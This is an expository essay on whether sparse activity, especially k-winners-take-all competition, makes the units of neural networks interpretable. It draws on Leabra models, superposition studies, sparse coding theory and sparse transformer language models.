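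The Leabra unit has strong weights from the middle horizontal bar in the lower left slot and to the output unit that names this bar. A person can therefore read from the weights what activates the unit and what it contributes to the answer. According to O'Reilly, the hidden units generally divided the task this way, by single bars within a slot.

The division wasn't perfectly clean. The unit in the plot, like many others, also had weak weights from other slots, which O'Reilly attributes to accidental correlations. A rough calculation shows how these could arise. Take a unit that is active whenever one particular bar is present, and consider the Hebbian term alone. The five pixels of that bar are always on when the unit is active, so their weights approach 1. A pixel in another slot is on for 17 of the 45 possible pairs of bars, so its weight should approach 0.38. With the settings O'Reilly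 used, Leabra's S-shaped function is

ŵ = 1 / (1 + [1.5(1 − w)/w]⁶),

which turns a weight of 0.38 into about 0.004. However, the bar appears in only about 20 of the 100 training patterns. If a pixel in another slot happens to be on in 11 of those 20, its weight is 0.55, and the function reduces this only to 0.23. By chance, six or seven of the 75 pixels in the other slots should reach at least that level. With more training patterns, such accidents would be rarer and the units would probably be cleaner.

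The plots are limited evidence that the units are readable. They show one unit from each network, chosen as typical, and O'Reilly doesn't report how many units fit the description. Spratling and Johnson's criterion would have provided that count. O'Reilly also didn't ask anyone to label the units or predict their activity.

The error rates don't measure how readable the units are. Both the feedforward and interactive networks had units that mixed several slots, but the feedforward network made errors on 40 percent of new patterns and the interactive network on 90 percent. O'Reilly attributes the difference to the feedback connections. The contributions of many mixed units can add up to a roughly correct answer in a feedforward network, but in an interactive network, feedback amplifies small differences between inputs, and the network settles into a state that matches none of the patterns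 it has learned. He tested this explanation by varying the strength of the feedback weights in another interactive network, which did worse on new patterns as the feedback got stronger.

He also compared the patterns of activity across all the hidden units for pairs of inputs that shared two or three of their four slots. If each unit responds to only one slot, the patterns should be about 75 percent similar when the inputs share three slots and 50 percent similar when they share two. If the units respond to combinations of slots, the similarity should be lower. Leabra came very close to both figures, while the interactive network fell clearly below them.

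This supports his account of generalization, but a network can pass the test without readable units. The feedforward and interactive networks also responded roughly in proportion to the overlap before training, when their weights were small and random and nobody could have labeled their units.

### Which ingredient was responsible?

Leabra differs from the interactive network in two ways, the competition and the Hebbian term. O'Reilly removed or changed some of the ingredients to see which ones mattered:

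| Network | kWTA | Hebbian term | Error-driven term | Errors on new patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | no | no | yes | 40.1% |
| Interactive | no | no | yes | about 90% |
| Interactive with kWTA | yes | no | yes | 99.2% |
| Hebbian learning with kWTA | yes | yes | no | could not learn the training patterns |
| Leabra, strict kWTA | yes | yes | yes | 23.9% |
| Leabra | yes | yes | yes | 13.8% |

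Adding k-winners-take-all alone raised the interactive network's error rate from about 90 to 99.2 percent, even though its hidden layer was as sparse as Leabra's. A sparse layer with random weights tends to respond very differently to similar inputs, since a small change in the input can change which units win. O'Reilly found this effect in Leabra before training, when its hidden patterns overlapped much less than the inputs did, but training removed it. Competition therefore produces units that initially depend on combinations of slots, and something other than competition has to turn them into units for single bars.

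The timing suggests that the Hebbian term improved Leabra's performance on new patterns. Leabra learned the 100 training patterns within about ten passes, but its performance on new patterns hardly improved until about 200 passes, when the Hebbian term drives most of the learning. In this task, the most reliable correlations for that term to learn are among the pixels of one bar and between the bar and its name.

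The table doesn't include the combination of error-driven and Hebbian learning without competition. O'Reilly expected Hebbian learning to work poorly without competition, but he did not report a test on this task. The ablations show that k-winners-take-all isn't enough for good generalization, but not whether it is necessary. They also don't show what made the units readable, since he shows no weights for the networks in the third, fourth and fifth rows.

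The structure of the task matters too. Every input contains exactly eight bars, so a nearly constant level of activity is appropriate, and the bars in different slots are independent. O'Reilly also tried a version with exceptions, in which the fourth output slot had to repeat the answer for the third if the last vertical bar in the fourth input slot was present. Leabra still did better than the other networks, though only slightly better than the feedforward network on the exceptions. Some of its hidden units had weights from that last bar and from the third input slot, and weights to the matching answer in the fourth output slot. These units are conjunctive, but a person can still read them because the modeller knows the rule they implement.

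O'Reilly also trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, which have no predefined list of parts. With 64 hidden units, Leabra misclassified 13.1 percent of new digits and the feedforward network 15.1 percent. A feedforward network with only 15 hidden units did slightly better than either, at 12 percent. O'Reilly doesn't describe what the hidden units represented in this task, so they may not be as readable as those in the bars task.

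### Rule units in a model of the prefrontal cortex

A later Leabra model gives a better comparison, because every version of it used k-winners-take-all. *Prefrontal Cortex and Flexible Cognitive Control* (Rougier, Noelle and colleagues, 2005) modelled the prefrontal cortex, a brain region that helps people follow rules. The stimuli varied along five dimensions, such as colour, size and shape, each with four possible values. The four tasks included naming a stimulus's value and deciding whether two stimuli matched. In every task, only one dimension mattered at a time. It stayed the same for 200 trials, and the network often had to discover it by trial and error.

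The full model had a prefrontal layer of 30 units, which could hold its pattern of activity from one trial to the next. A separate gating unit kept the pattern stable when an answer earned an unexpected reward and cleared it when an expected reward did not come. After training on all four tasks, each of the 30 units had strong weights to the values of a single dimension. For example, one group of units represented colour and another represented shape. Rougier and colleagues show the weights of all 30 units, which is much stronger evidence than showing one typical unit.

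Other versions of the model had the same learning rules and kind of competition, but their units were harder to read. When the team trained the full model on only two tasks, or removed the gating unit, the pattern appeared only partly. In a version with no prefrontal layer, it was almost absent, and the units tended to store particular combinations of stimulus values and responses.

The gating explains much of the difference. While colour is the relevant dimension, the same prefrontal units stay active as the stimulus changes from red to blue to green, so their connections to all the colours grow stronger. A unit that also represents shape will contribute to wrong answers. After an error, the gating inhibits the units that were active, and the connections of these mixed units gradually weaken. With only two tasks, the network can use different units for each, but this becomes less efficient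 as the number of tasks grows.

Rougier and colleagues also put a number on how clearly a unit stands for one dimension. They compared the unit's weights w with five templates t, one for each dimension. A template has a 1 for every value of its own dimension and a 0 for everything else. The score is

d = max |cos(w, t)| / Σ |cos(w, t)|,

where the cosine measures how similar two patterns are, and the sum runs over the five templates. A unit with equal weights to all the colours and no others scores 1. A unit with equal weights to all the colours and all the shapes scores 0.5, and one with equal weights to everything scores 0.2. However, a unit with a weight to red alone also scores 1, because its similarity to the other four templates is zero. The score shows whether a unit mixes dimensions, but can't distinguish a unit for colour from a unit for red. For that, one has to look at the plotted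 weights.

A network's average score had a correlation of 0.97 with its performance on new stimuli. However, this result comes from only four types of network, which also differed in architecture and training. The full model trained on all four tasks was right about 85 percent of the time on stimuli it had not encountered in the task being tested.

There is also some evidence that the network uses these units. When Rougier and colleagues removed 30 percent of the prefrontal units from a trained model, it became slower at naming the colour a word was printed in, like patients with damage to the left frontal lobe. Removing more units made the model more likely to keep following an old rule after the rule had changed. These lesions test only the layer as a whole. Testing a single label, such as "colour", would mean removing only the colour units and checking whether the model still followed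 rules about shape.

The team did not expect such neat units in every task, and they suggest that distributed codes may work better for tasks with graded similarities, such as recognizing faces. Object recognition models are harder to inspect for the same reason. *Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition* (O'Reilly, Wyatte and colleagues, 2013) describes LVis, a model of the brain's visual pathways that learned to recognize 100 categories of objects despite changes in position, rotation, size and lighting, and even when objects were partly hidden. Photographs of chairs and bicycles have no known set of features like the ten bars or five dimensions, so an observer has no templates to compare with the weights and has to label the units some other way. High accuracy doesn't help identify what the units represent, as the feedforward network in the bars task showed.

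### Readable units without enforced sparsity

Dense networks can learn readable units too. The best-known case is a network Geoffrey Hinton presented in 1986, which learned the relationships in two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. The input had a separate unit for each person, so it contained no information about what people had in common. The network had to encode each person in a layer of only six units, which did not compete with each other. After training, one of the six distinguished the English from the Italians, another represented the person's generation, and another the branch of the family.

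These units are readable for much the same reason as O'Reilly's bars. Nationality, generation and branch are nearly independent properties, the answers depend on them, and a layer of six units is too small to store every person separately. NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text, was harder to read unit by unit. Its developers, Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg, found the clearest structure by grouping whole patterns of hidden activity, which separated vowels from consonants.

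The demands of a task can also produce selective units. In 2014, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which carry activity from one step to the next, to remember words. When a network had to hold several words at once, it learned units that each responded to a single letter or word, and it learned more such units as the number of words increased. Although nobody imposed sparsity, the task pushed the networks to avoid the ghost items that appear when dense patterns are superimposed, and selective units are one way to do that.

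Sparse activity can be a by-product of learning simple features. Lococode, a method described by Schmidhuber, trains a network to reproduce its input using weights that need as little precision as possible. It sets no limit on activity. According to his analysis, if a few simple causes can explain the input, the hidden layer tends to code each input with as few simple, independent features as possible. In that case, readable units and sparse activity have a common cause, so finding them together doesn't show that sparsity made the units readable.

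Not all dense networks learn readable units. O'Reilly's two dense networks had the same independent bars to discover, but their units still mixed several slots. They had 100 hidden units and only 100 training patterns, so many arrangements of weights would have solved the task, and error-driven learning does not favor the readable ones. Combining competition with Hebbian learning is one way to favor them, and a narrow layer or a demanding memory task may be another.

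### Does a readable unit make a code local?

Researchers disagree about what a readable unit implies about the code as a whole. Roy defends the localist view, on which a unit is localist if its activity has a meaning on its own. He cites David Plaut and James McClelland for the usual objection that a cell can be called localist only if it is shown to respond to only one class of stimulus, such as one person. Roy replies that even the letter units in the 1981 reading model would fail this test.

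The recordings from human brains that Roy collects show why the objection is hard to dismiss. One neuron fired for pictures of the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower but not for other landmarks. Another fired for a spider and a snake but not for other animals. Labels that are easy to think of afterwards, such as "famous towers" or "frightening animals", have been checked only against the pictures the patients saw, as with the face cells.

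An experiment by Moran Cerf and colleagues in 2010 comes closer to a prediction test. In each patient, they found four neurons that each responded to a different image. The patient then saw two of these images superimposed, each at half strength, and tried to bring out one of them by thinking about it. Every tenth of a second, a computer adjusted the picture according to which neurons were firing more. The patients succeeded in 596 of 864 trials (69 percent), failed in 202, and ran out of time in 66. The labels were good enough to identify which of two images a person had in mind. That is less than Plaut and McClelland ask for, since the neurons could also have responded to things outside the experiment.

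In a small model, an observer can settle such questions by checking the inputs. O'Reilly's unit for the middle horizontal bar should be active for roughly a fifth of all possible inputs, or about 820,000 patterns. The unit is localist if the relevant class is "patterns with this bar" and distributed if each whole pattern counts as a separate item, but its label is equally useful either way. Spratling and Johnson note that distributed codes whose units stand for meaningful parts are common, and that some researchers call them featural codes. A person has to read several units to identify a whole pattern in such a code, but can read them one at a time.

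## When does sparse activity make a unit readable, and when does it not?

Small networks have learned readable units both with and without competition, so limiting activity can't fully explain why units are readable. The theoretical argument for sparsity starts with linear codes, where single units have no special status compared with combinations of units. A sparsity constraint gives single units that status, and if the features in the input seldom occur together, the sparsest code tends to have one unit per feature. Each step of this argument depends on conditions that a network may not meet.

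### Why the axes of a linear code need not mean anything

Suppose a layer has two units that output weighted sums with no threshold. The first outputs a, the strength of a vertical line in an image, and the second outputs b, the strength of a horizontal line. Both are easy to label. Replacing them with units that output (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2 rotates the axes of the code by 45 degrees. The new code contains the same information, since subtracting the second output from the first and dividing by √2 gives a, and adding the two and dividing by √2 gives b. If the weights of the next layer change to match, the network behaves exactly as before. But each unit now responds to both kinds of line, so neither has a simple label.

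Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give the general form of this argument. In the linear version of their network, a layer h = Wx compresses the input x, and the same weights in reverse, Wᵀh, reconstruct it. For any rotation O, replacing W with OW gives

(OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW,

because Oᵀ undoes the rotation. All the rotated networks therefore compute the same thing, and training has no reason to prefer the one whose units have labels.

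Elhage and colleagues say that a layer has a "privileged basis" if something about the network makes its units different from other directions. Word embeddings don't have one, which helps explain why the top words of a GloVe dimension can be as unrelated as "robes" and "dioceses". The features may still exist as directions. For example, subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "woman" gives a direction for gender, but it need not line up with any single dimension.

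A method can also choose the axes by a rule unrelated to features. Principal components analysis, for example, picks perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Olshausen and Field (1996, *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*) applied principal components analysis to small patches of photographs, and the resulting patterns spread over the whole patch. They point out that noise with the same mix of coarse and fine detail gives patterns that look identical, so these axes contain no information about the lines and edges in the photographs.

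The rotation argument applies in full only to linear layers. Most hidden layers set negative sums to zero, so rotating a and b before that step changes how the network behaves. Such layers have a privileged basis even when their codes are dense. K-winners-take-all also creates a privileged basis, because a rotation changes which units rank among the top k. However, Elhage and colleagues stress that a privileged basis only encourages features to line up with units. O'Reilly's two dense networks had a privileged basis, and their units still mixed several slots.

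### How a sparsity cost chooses the axes

Olshausen and Field wanted a code for images that keeps the information and has as little activity as possible. They treated an image as a sum of patterns, each multiplied by an activation aᵢ, and minimized

E = (reconstruction error)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ),

where λ sets the weight of the sparsity term and σ is a scaling constant. For S they tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −e^(−x²), with similar results.

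These functions all give concentrated activity a lower penalty than spread-out activity with the same sum of squares. Suppose one code represents an input with a single activation of 1, and a rotated code represents it with two activations of 0.71. With S = |x| and both constants set to 1, the penalty is 1 for the first code and 1.41 for the second. With the logarithm, the penalties are 0.69 and 0.81.

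Whether this favours readable units depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose the vertical and horizontal lines are independent and each is present with probability p. A code with one unit per line has 2p active units on average. In the rotated code, both units are active whenever either line is present (unless the two cancel), so the average is 2p(2 − p), which is 2 − p times as many. That is 1.9 times as many if each line is present in 10 percent of the images, but only 1.1 times as many at 90 percent. If both lines are always present, the averages are equal, so counting active units gives no reason to prefer either code.

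Olshausen and Field first tested their method on three sets of artificial images, each image made from a few known parts. The parts were single pixels in one set, striped gratings in another and small, overlapping striped patches in the third. The method recovered the parts in all three sets. They then trained 192 units on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, most units had learned a short edge or stripe with a particular position, orientation and width, much like cells in the first visual area of the brain. Such a unit is easy to label, and a reader can use the label to know what to look for in a new image.

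One conjecture is that natural images have a sparse structure, meaning that a few descriptors from a large set are enough to describe any one image. Results on artificial images support the method, but nobody has a list of a landscape's true parts to compare with the learned features.

In the study, activity was already fairly sparse before training. Kurtosis, which is high when most activations are close to zero and a few are large, was 7 with random patterns and 20 with the learned ones. The sparsity term alone had made activity sparse with the random patterns, so sparse activity isn't a sign that a network has found meaningful features.

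The method also needs both terms of its objective. Without the reconstruction term, it could reach perfect sparsity by keeping every unit inactive. K-winners-take-all only limits how many units are active, so the learning rule or the task has to make those units carry useful information.

### A theorem about unique sparse codes

Olshausen and Field's artificial tests raise the question of whether a different sparse code could have described the same images equally well. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that under certain conditions none could. They assume that each data point y consists of n numbers and is a mixture y = Aa. The matrix A has one column for each of m features, and the vector a contains the strengths of the features, at most k of which are nonzero. The learner sees only the data and looks for its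 own matrix B and codes b. The theorem requires that:

- No two different sets of strengths, each with at most k nonzero entries, give the same data point. This is the "spark condition" on A.
- The data include enough examples of every possible combination of k features.
- The learner reconstructs every data point exactly, with a matrix of m columns and at most k nonzero entries in each code.

The learner's columns and codes must then match the original ones, except for their order and scale. In symbols, A = BPD and b = PDa, where P reorders the entries and D rescales them. This rules out a rotation. Reordering and rescaling don't affect whether a person can read a unit, since it doesn't matter which unit detects the vertical line or how large its numbers are.

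The reason is easiest to see for k = 1. Every data point is a multiple of one column of A, and the learner must reproduce it as a multiple of one column of B, so each column of A is parallel to a column of B. No two columns of A can be parallel to the same column of B, because they would then be parallel to each other and would give the same data, which the spark condition rules out. The columns therefore match one to one. The proof for larger k is harder.

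The theorem guarantees uniqueness for a suitable set of k·C(m, k)² examples, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of m. If the strengths are random, k + 1 examples of each combination are enough, with probability one. For 40 features with eight present at a time, there are about 77 million combinations, and nine examples of each come to about 692 million. Hillar and Sommer expect smaller samples to be enough, and Olshausen and Field's experiments also suggest this.

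The theorem requires exact reconstruction, which is a strict condition. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse networks that reconstructed artificial data moderately well but missed nearly all the features. A k-winners-take-all layer is even further from the theorem's conditions, because it chooses the most excited units whether or not they could reconstruct the input. The theorem shows that sparsity can be enough to determine the features, but it doesn't guarantee that a given network will find them.

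Hillar and Sommer also describe a learner that receives image patches compressed to half their size by a random matrix. Its learned columns look like noise, but correlating each unit's activity with the original patches reveals the familiar edges and stripes. A person could therefore label these units by looking at what activates them, but not by looking at their weights alone.

### More features than units

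The theorem allows the number of features m to exceed the number of measurements n. If few features are present at a time, a layer can represent many more features than it has units, which is called superposition. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) states that the directions of the represented features can all be perpendicular if there are no more features than dimensions, but that some must overlap if there are more. The features then can't all have units of their own.

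The simplest case has two features, with positive strengths a and b, and one unit that outputs a − b. The output is a when only the first feature is present and −b when only the second is, so the next layer can recover either feature by setting values of the wrong sign to zero. This fails only when both features are present, so sharing a unit causes far fewer errors when features are rare. If the features are independent, both are present in a quarter of inputs when each occurs in half of them, but in only one input in 400 when each occurs in 5 percent.

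Elhage and colleagues found the same trend in trained networks. When they compressed five features into two dimensions, a network whose features were always present kept only the two most important ones. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

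The layers in these networks were linear, so their axes meant nothing. To study single units, the team added a function that sets negative activations to zero, and trained networks with ten features of decreasing importance and only five hidden units. For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest error:

| Chance that a feature is present | How the best network used its five units |
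|---|---|
| 50% or more | Each unit represented one feature |
| 20 to 50% | Three units represented one feature each, and two units shared three features |
| 15% | Two units represented one feature each, and three units shared five features |
| 12% | One unit represented one feature, and four units shared six features |
| 5 to 8% | All five units shared eight features |
| 4% or less | Each feature activated a pair of units |

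In this experiment, the more active units are the readable ones. In the first row, each unit is active for at least half of the inputs and has one meaning. In the last row, five units form ten pairs, so each feature can have its own pair. Each unit then belongs to four pairs and responds to four unrelated features. If each feature is present 4 percent of the time, a unit is active for 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15 percent, of the inputs, which is about as sparse as a typical Leabra layer.

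This result complicates the case for sparsity, because when features are rare, it is easier for a sparse code to line up with them but also easier for a network to store several in one unit. Elhage and colleagues' networks had no limit on activity. Such a limit might have changed how they shared their units, but a network with five units for ten features would still have had to share units or drop some features.

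Elhage and colleagues caution that it is unclear how far the result generalizes. The function that sets negative activations to zero did not help their network, which learned to work around it where possible. They also chose the features themselves, but nobody knows how many features a real network has.

### A counting example

The following illustration shows how little the level of activity reveals about what units mean. It compares two imaginary layers of 100 units.

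In case A, as in O'Reilly's bars task, there are 40 features, and eight are present in each input. Each feature has two or three units of its own, 2.5 on average, so about 20 units are active at a time. Each unit represents only one feature, so when a unit for the top bar of the first slot is active, that bar is present.

In case B, there are 3,200 features, each present with a probability of 0.00625, so an average input contains 20. The numbers come from Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, in which each feature is a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions. Here, the features instead go to the 100 units at random, 32 to each. A unit is active if at least one of its features is present, which happens with probability

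1 − (1 − 0.00625)³² = 0.18.

About 18 units are therefore active at a time. When a unit is active, the chance that a given feature of that unit is present is 0.00625/0.18, or about 3.4 percent. A label naming just one of the unit's features will therefore be wrong about 29 out of every 30 times the unit is active.

Both layers score about 0.8 on the sparseness formula, whether it is applied to single inputs or single units, but only the units in case A are readable. With a list of all 32 features, an observer could predict perfectly when a unit in case B fires, but the list would not help them work out which of those features is in the input.

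Adding units solves the problem while hardly changing the number that are active:

| Units | Features per unit | Average number of active units | Share of inputs that activate a unit | Chance that a given feature is present when its unit is active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 | 18 | 18% | 3.4% |
| 320 | 10 | 19 | 6.1% | 10% |
| 800 | 4 | 20 | 2.5% | 25% |
| 1,600 | 2 | 20 | 1.2% | 50% |
| 3,200 | 1 | 20 | 0.6% | 100% |

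A modeller who knew only that k was about 20 couldn't tell these layers apart.

The example assumes that features are independent and either on or off, that each feature in case B activates only one unit, and that the features sharing a unit have nothing in common. The last assumption matters most, because if a unit's 32 features were all species of fish, "fish" would be an accurate label. A network might well group features this way if related features require similar responses, so case B is close to the worst case.

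No later analysis could separate two features that activate the same unit and no other, because their columns in Hillar and Sommer's matrix are parallel, which violates the spark condition. If the features were instead random directions across all 100 units, with graded activations, no two would be parallel. A second network could then in principle separate them, as sparse autoencoders rely on, but the units themselves would still be unreadable.

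### Units that respond to combinations

A unit can also be hard to read because it responds to a combination of features and to none of them alone. Some models use sparse activity to produce these conjunctive units on purpose. Norman and O’Reilly (2003), in *Modeling Hippocampal and Neocortical Contributions to Recognition Memory*, built one model of the hippocampus and another of the nearby cortex, which learns what many events have in common. Both use kWTA, with these levels of activity:

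| Layer | Units | Share active | Number active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entorhinal cortex (the hippocampus's input) | 240 | 10% | 24 |
| Dentate gyrus | 1,600 | 1% | 16 |
| CA3 | 480 | 4% | about 19 |
| CA1 | 640 | 10% | 64 |
| Layer in the cortical model | 1,920 | 10% | 192 |

The dentate gyrus and CA3 keep memories distinct by representing similar events with mostly different units, a process neuroscientists call pattern separation. For example, someone who parks in the same garage every day needs to remember today's space without confusing it with yesterday's.

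A rough calculation shows why very sparse activity leads to conjunctive units. The model's input has 24 features, such as colour or shape, each with ten possible values, so 24 of the 240 entorhinal units are active. Each unit in the dentate gyrus receives connections from a random 60 of the 240, of which six are active on average. If all the weights were equal, only about 1.6 percent of the units would have 11 or more active connections. Since just 1 percent can win, a winner needs about 11 of its preferred values at once, which is too many for a short label to describe. Most of the units that reach 11 have exactly 11, so changing a single input value can be enough to make them lose.

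To test pattern separation, Norman and O'Reilly gave their hippocampal and cortical models pairs of similar inputs and measured how much the resulting patterns overlapped. The patterns overlapped less than the inputs did in both models, but the effect was much stronger in CA3 than in the cortical layer. In a related memory test, an unstudied item triggered no recall in the hippocampal model unless it shared more than 60 percent of its features with a studied item.

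The separation breaks down when all the inputs are very similar. The CA3 units most sensitive to the common features then win repeatedly, and the model starts to recall these features even for items it never studied. So very sparse activity doesn't guarantee conjunctive units either, because the outcome also depends on how much the inputs overlap.

Random weights are enough to produce pattern separation. O'Reilly found this in his bars network, where training then removed the effect. An untrained kWTA layer is thus as sparse as a trained one, but its units respond to arbitrary mixtures.

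The fruit fly's sense of smell uses a sparse random code, which Sanjoy Dasgupta, Charles Stevens and Saket Navlakha described as an algorithm in 2017. Signals from about 50 smell channels reach about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells. Each Kenyon cell receives input from about six channels, chosen largely at random, and an inhibitory neuron then silences all but about the most excited 5 percent of the cells. This is close to k-winners-take-all with random weights. Similar odours activate overlapping sets of cells, which lets the fly learn which smells to approach or avoid. There are almost 16 million ways to choose six channels from 50, so the Kenyon cells sample only a tiny, arbitrary fraction of them. An observer could list a cell's inputs, but there is no reason to expect them to correspond to a meaningful kind of smell.

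### When a combination has a name

Some conjunctive units are readable. In *Lateral Inhibition Overcomes Limits of Temporal Difference Learning*, Rafati and Noelle (2015) studied a simulated agent that had to reach a goal in a square field while avoiding puddles. It had to learn how much reward to expect from each location. Ordinary networks had failed at this task, probably because changing the estimate for one location also changed those for distant locations. An earlier researcher had solved it with a hand-built code in which each unit was active only when the agent's x coordinate was in one range and its y coordinate was in another.

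Rafati and Noelle replaced the hand-built code with a learned layer in which kWTA let 22 of 220 units be highly active. They wanted sparse conjunctive codes because these confine learning to nearby locations. Each unit in the hand-built code depends on two conditions at once. Unlike a random combination of 11 features, these conditions define a simple region in space, so a person can describe the unit as "the agent is in this patch of the field" and predict exactly when it will be active.

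A task can also require units to represent combinations of features. If separate units represent colours and shapes, a blue triangle with a red square activates the same four units as a red triangle with a blue square. O'Reilly discusses this "binding problem" in *Modeling Integration and Dissociation in Brain and Cognitive Development*. A unit for "blue triangle" would solve the problem, but the number of such units grows quickly. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 units for single features and 100 for pairs. Adding ten sizes raises this to 30 units for single features and 1,000 for combinations of colour, shape and size.

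He therefore favours a compromise in which each unit responds to several combinations and the pattern over many units identifies the objects. He believes such codes are found throughout the brain. If he is right, the units of a realistic cognitive model should often be hard to read one at a time, even when the model learns well. In the bars task, each bar has its own position and its own output, so the network doesn't need to represent which features belong together.

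### What sparsity needs in order to help

The first requirement is having enough units for the features. Elhage and colleagues expect real networks to fall short because the number of potentially useful features is enormous. In language, for example, a single famous person could be a feature, even though very few words refer to that person. They suggest defining a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a unit to. They admit this definition is slightly circular, but it means that the shortage of units depends on network size.

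Very large numbers of units can cause the opposite problem, where units represent combinations of features instead of single features. Suppose again that two independent lines are each present in 10 percent of images. Separate units for the lines give an average of 0.2 active units. Three units, for "vertical only", "horizontal only" and "both", give a slightly sparser average of 0.19. At the extreme, the sparsest code has one unit for every possible input. In case A, the 40 features can form about 77 million sets of eight, far too many for 100 units, so the network has to reuse units across inputs. Limiting the number of units therefore helps favour single features over combinations.

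The features must also be fairly independent of each other. If the two lines each occur in 10 percent of images but appear together nine times out of ten, an average of 0.2 units are active per image with a separate unit for each line, compared with 0.11 with the three conjunctive units. A sparsity penalty would then strongly favour a unit for the pair. This can be reasonable, since a vertical and a horizontal line that nearly always appear together may be parts of one object, but an observer looking for a separate unit for each line wouldn't find them.

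The right k depends on how many features an input contains and how many units each feature has. In case A, k should be about 20. If k were 4, the layer couldn't activate a separate unit for each of the eight features, so it would have to leave some out or use units that stand for several. If k were 40, about 20 of the winners would be units whose features are absent. When the number of features varies, as with the strokes of E and L, no single k is right for every input. If each feature in case B had its own unit, a k of 20 would be exactly right for only about 9 percent of the inputs.

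Finally, learning has to turn the initial mixtures into units for single features. O'Reilly credits Hebbian learning with doing this in the bars task. Norman and O'Reilly's hippocampal model also combines Hebbian learning with kWTA, but its units remain conjunctive. The two models differ in both their sparsity and their training data. The hippocampal model is trained on a short list of items that it has to keep distinct, so learning strengthens whichever combination of features won for each item. The bars network is trained on its 100 patterns hundreds of times, and each bar appears in about 20 of them, alongside different bars. A unit that depends on one bar can win in all of those patterns, far more than a unit that depends on a particular combination.

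## Does k-winners-take-all during training make language-model neurons readable?

Language models are a harder test of k-winners-take-all than the bars task, because nobody has a list of the features in English text, and there are probably far more of them than a layer has units. But a language model trains on billions of words, in which most common features appear in many different combinations.

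### From accuracy and robustness to readability

Researchers first brought k-winners-take-all into modern machine learning to improve performance. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) applied it to autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input through a hidden layer. Each hidden unit computed a weighted sum, and the layer kept the k largest sums and set the rest to zero. Earlier methods had combined sparsity with other techniques, and Makhzani and Frey wanted to test the effect of sparsity alone. On two sets of images, their codes led to better classification than three established methods and were very fast to compute.

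Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019), in *How Can We Be So Dense?*, had a different goal. They worked at Numenta, a company that bases its algorithms on theories of the cortex, and they wanted networks that tolerate noise. Their k-winners layer also includes a correction called boosting, which acts on units that win too often or too rarely. The layer multiplies each unit's activation by

b = exp[β(k/n − d)]

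before it ranks them, where d is the share of recent inputs for which the unit won and β is 1 or 1.5. Suppose 100 of 1,000 units can win and β is 1.5. A unit that has been winning for 30 percent of inputs competes as if its activation were 26 percent lower, and one that never wins competes as if its activation were 16 percent higher. The winners then output their original activations.

A plain k-winners rule allows a unit to be active for every input. Boosting discourages this, but it also pushes all units towards being active equally often, even if the features they could represent occur at different frequencies.

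Ahmad and Scheinkman's best sparse network classified 99.1 percent of noise-free handwritten digits correctly, and their best dense network classified 99.3 percent correctly. Averaged over eleven levels of noise, the sparse network's accuracy was 94 percent and the dense network's was 88 percent. The sparse layers needed 10 to 20 times fewer multiplications but ran no faster, because the software of the time couldn't take advantage of the reduction. Ahmad and Scheinkman didn't examine what the units represented.

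K-winners-take-all reached interpretability research under the name TopK. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) took the rule from Makhzani and Frey and used it to choose which latents of a sparse autoencoder stay active. According to the paper, one benefit is that setting small activations to zero makes the remaining ones more consistent in meaning. Because a sparse autoencoder is added to a finished model, training a language model with the rule in its own layers is a more direct test of whether the rule makes neurons readable.

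### Eight active units out of 8,192

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates in two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one token to another. Feedforward layers process each token separately. They compute the activations of a wide layer of units, then convert those activations back into a list of the original length. Researchers usually mean these units when they refer to a language model's neurons.

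In the Sparse Transformer, which Korznikov and colleagues built as a testbed for interpretability methods, a feedforward layer computes

y = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x)).

Here x is the token's list of 256 numbers, V_in holds the weights into the units, and V_out holds the weights out of them. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, and TopK keeps only the K largest values. Each active unit contributes a fixed list of 256 numbers multiplied by its activation, so the output of a layer with K = 8 is the sum of eight of these scaled lists.

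The main model has five feedforward layers with 8,192 units each. With eight winners, 0.1 percent of a layer is active for each token, compared with 25 percent in O'Reilly's bars network. The count is strict, as in Leabra's basic rule.

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. They trained one model for each combination of seven widths, from 256 to 16,384 units per layer, and five sparsity levels (8, 16, 32 or 64 winners, or no limit). Each model trained on about 4.9 billion tokens. Every 1,000 steps, they gave new random weights to any unit that was active for fewer than five tokens in a million.

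They then ran the automated labelling and sorting test on 100 random units from each of four models:

| Model | Units per layer | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 0.500 | – |
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, eight winners | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

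This is the clearest evidence so far that k-winners-take-all can make the units of a language model readable, mainly because the two dense models match the sparse one in loss and in width.

### Why the dense controls matter

The sparse model is very wide, which alone could make its units more readable, since a layer with more units has less need to store several features in one. The dense model with 8,192 units controls for this. Widening the dense layers from 256 to 8,192 units raised the score by about 0.10, and limiting the wide layers to eight winners raised it by another 0.20. If the sparse model had been compared only with the narrow dense one, the whole 0.30 would have seemed to come from sparsity.

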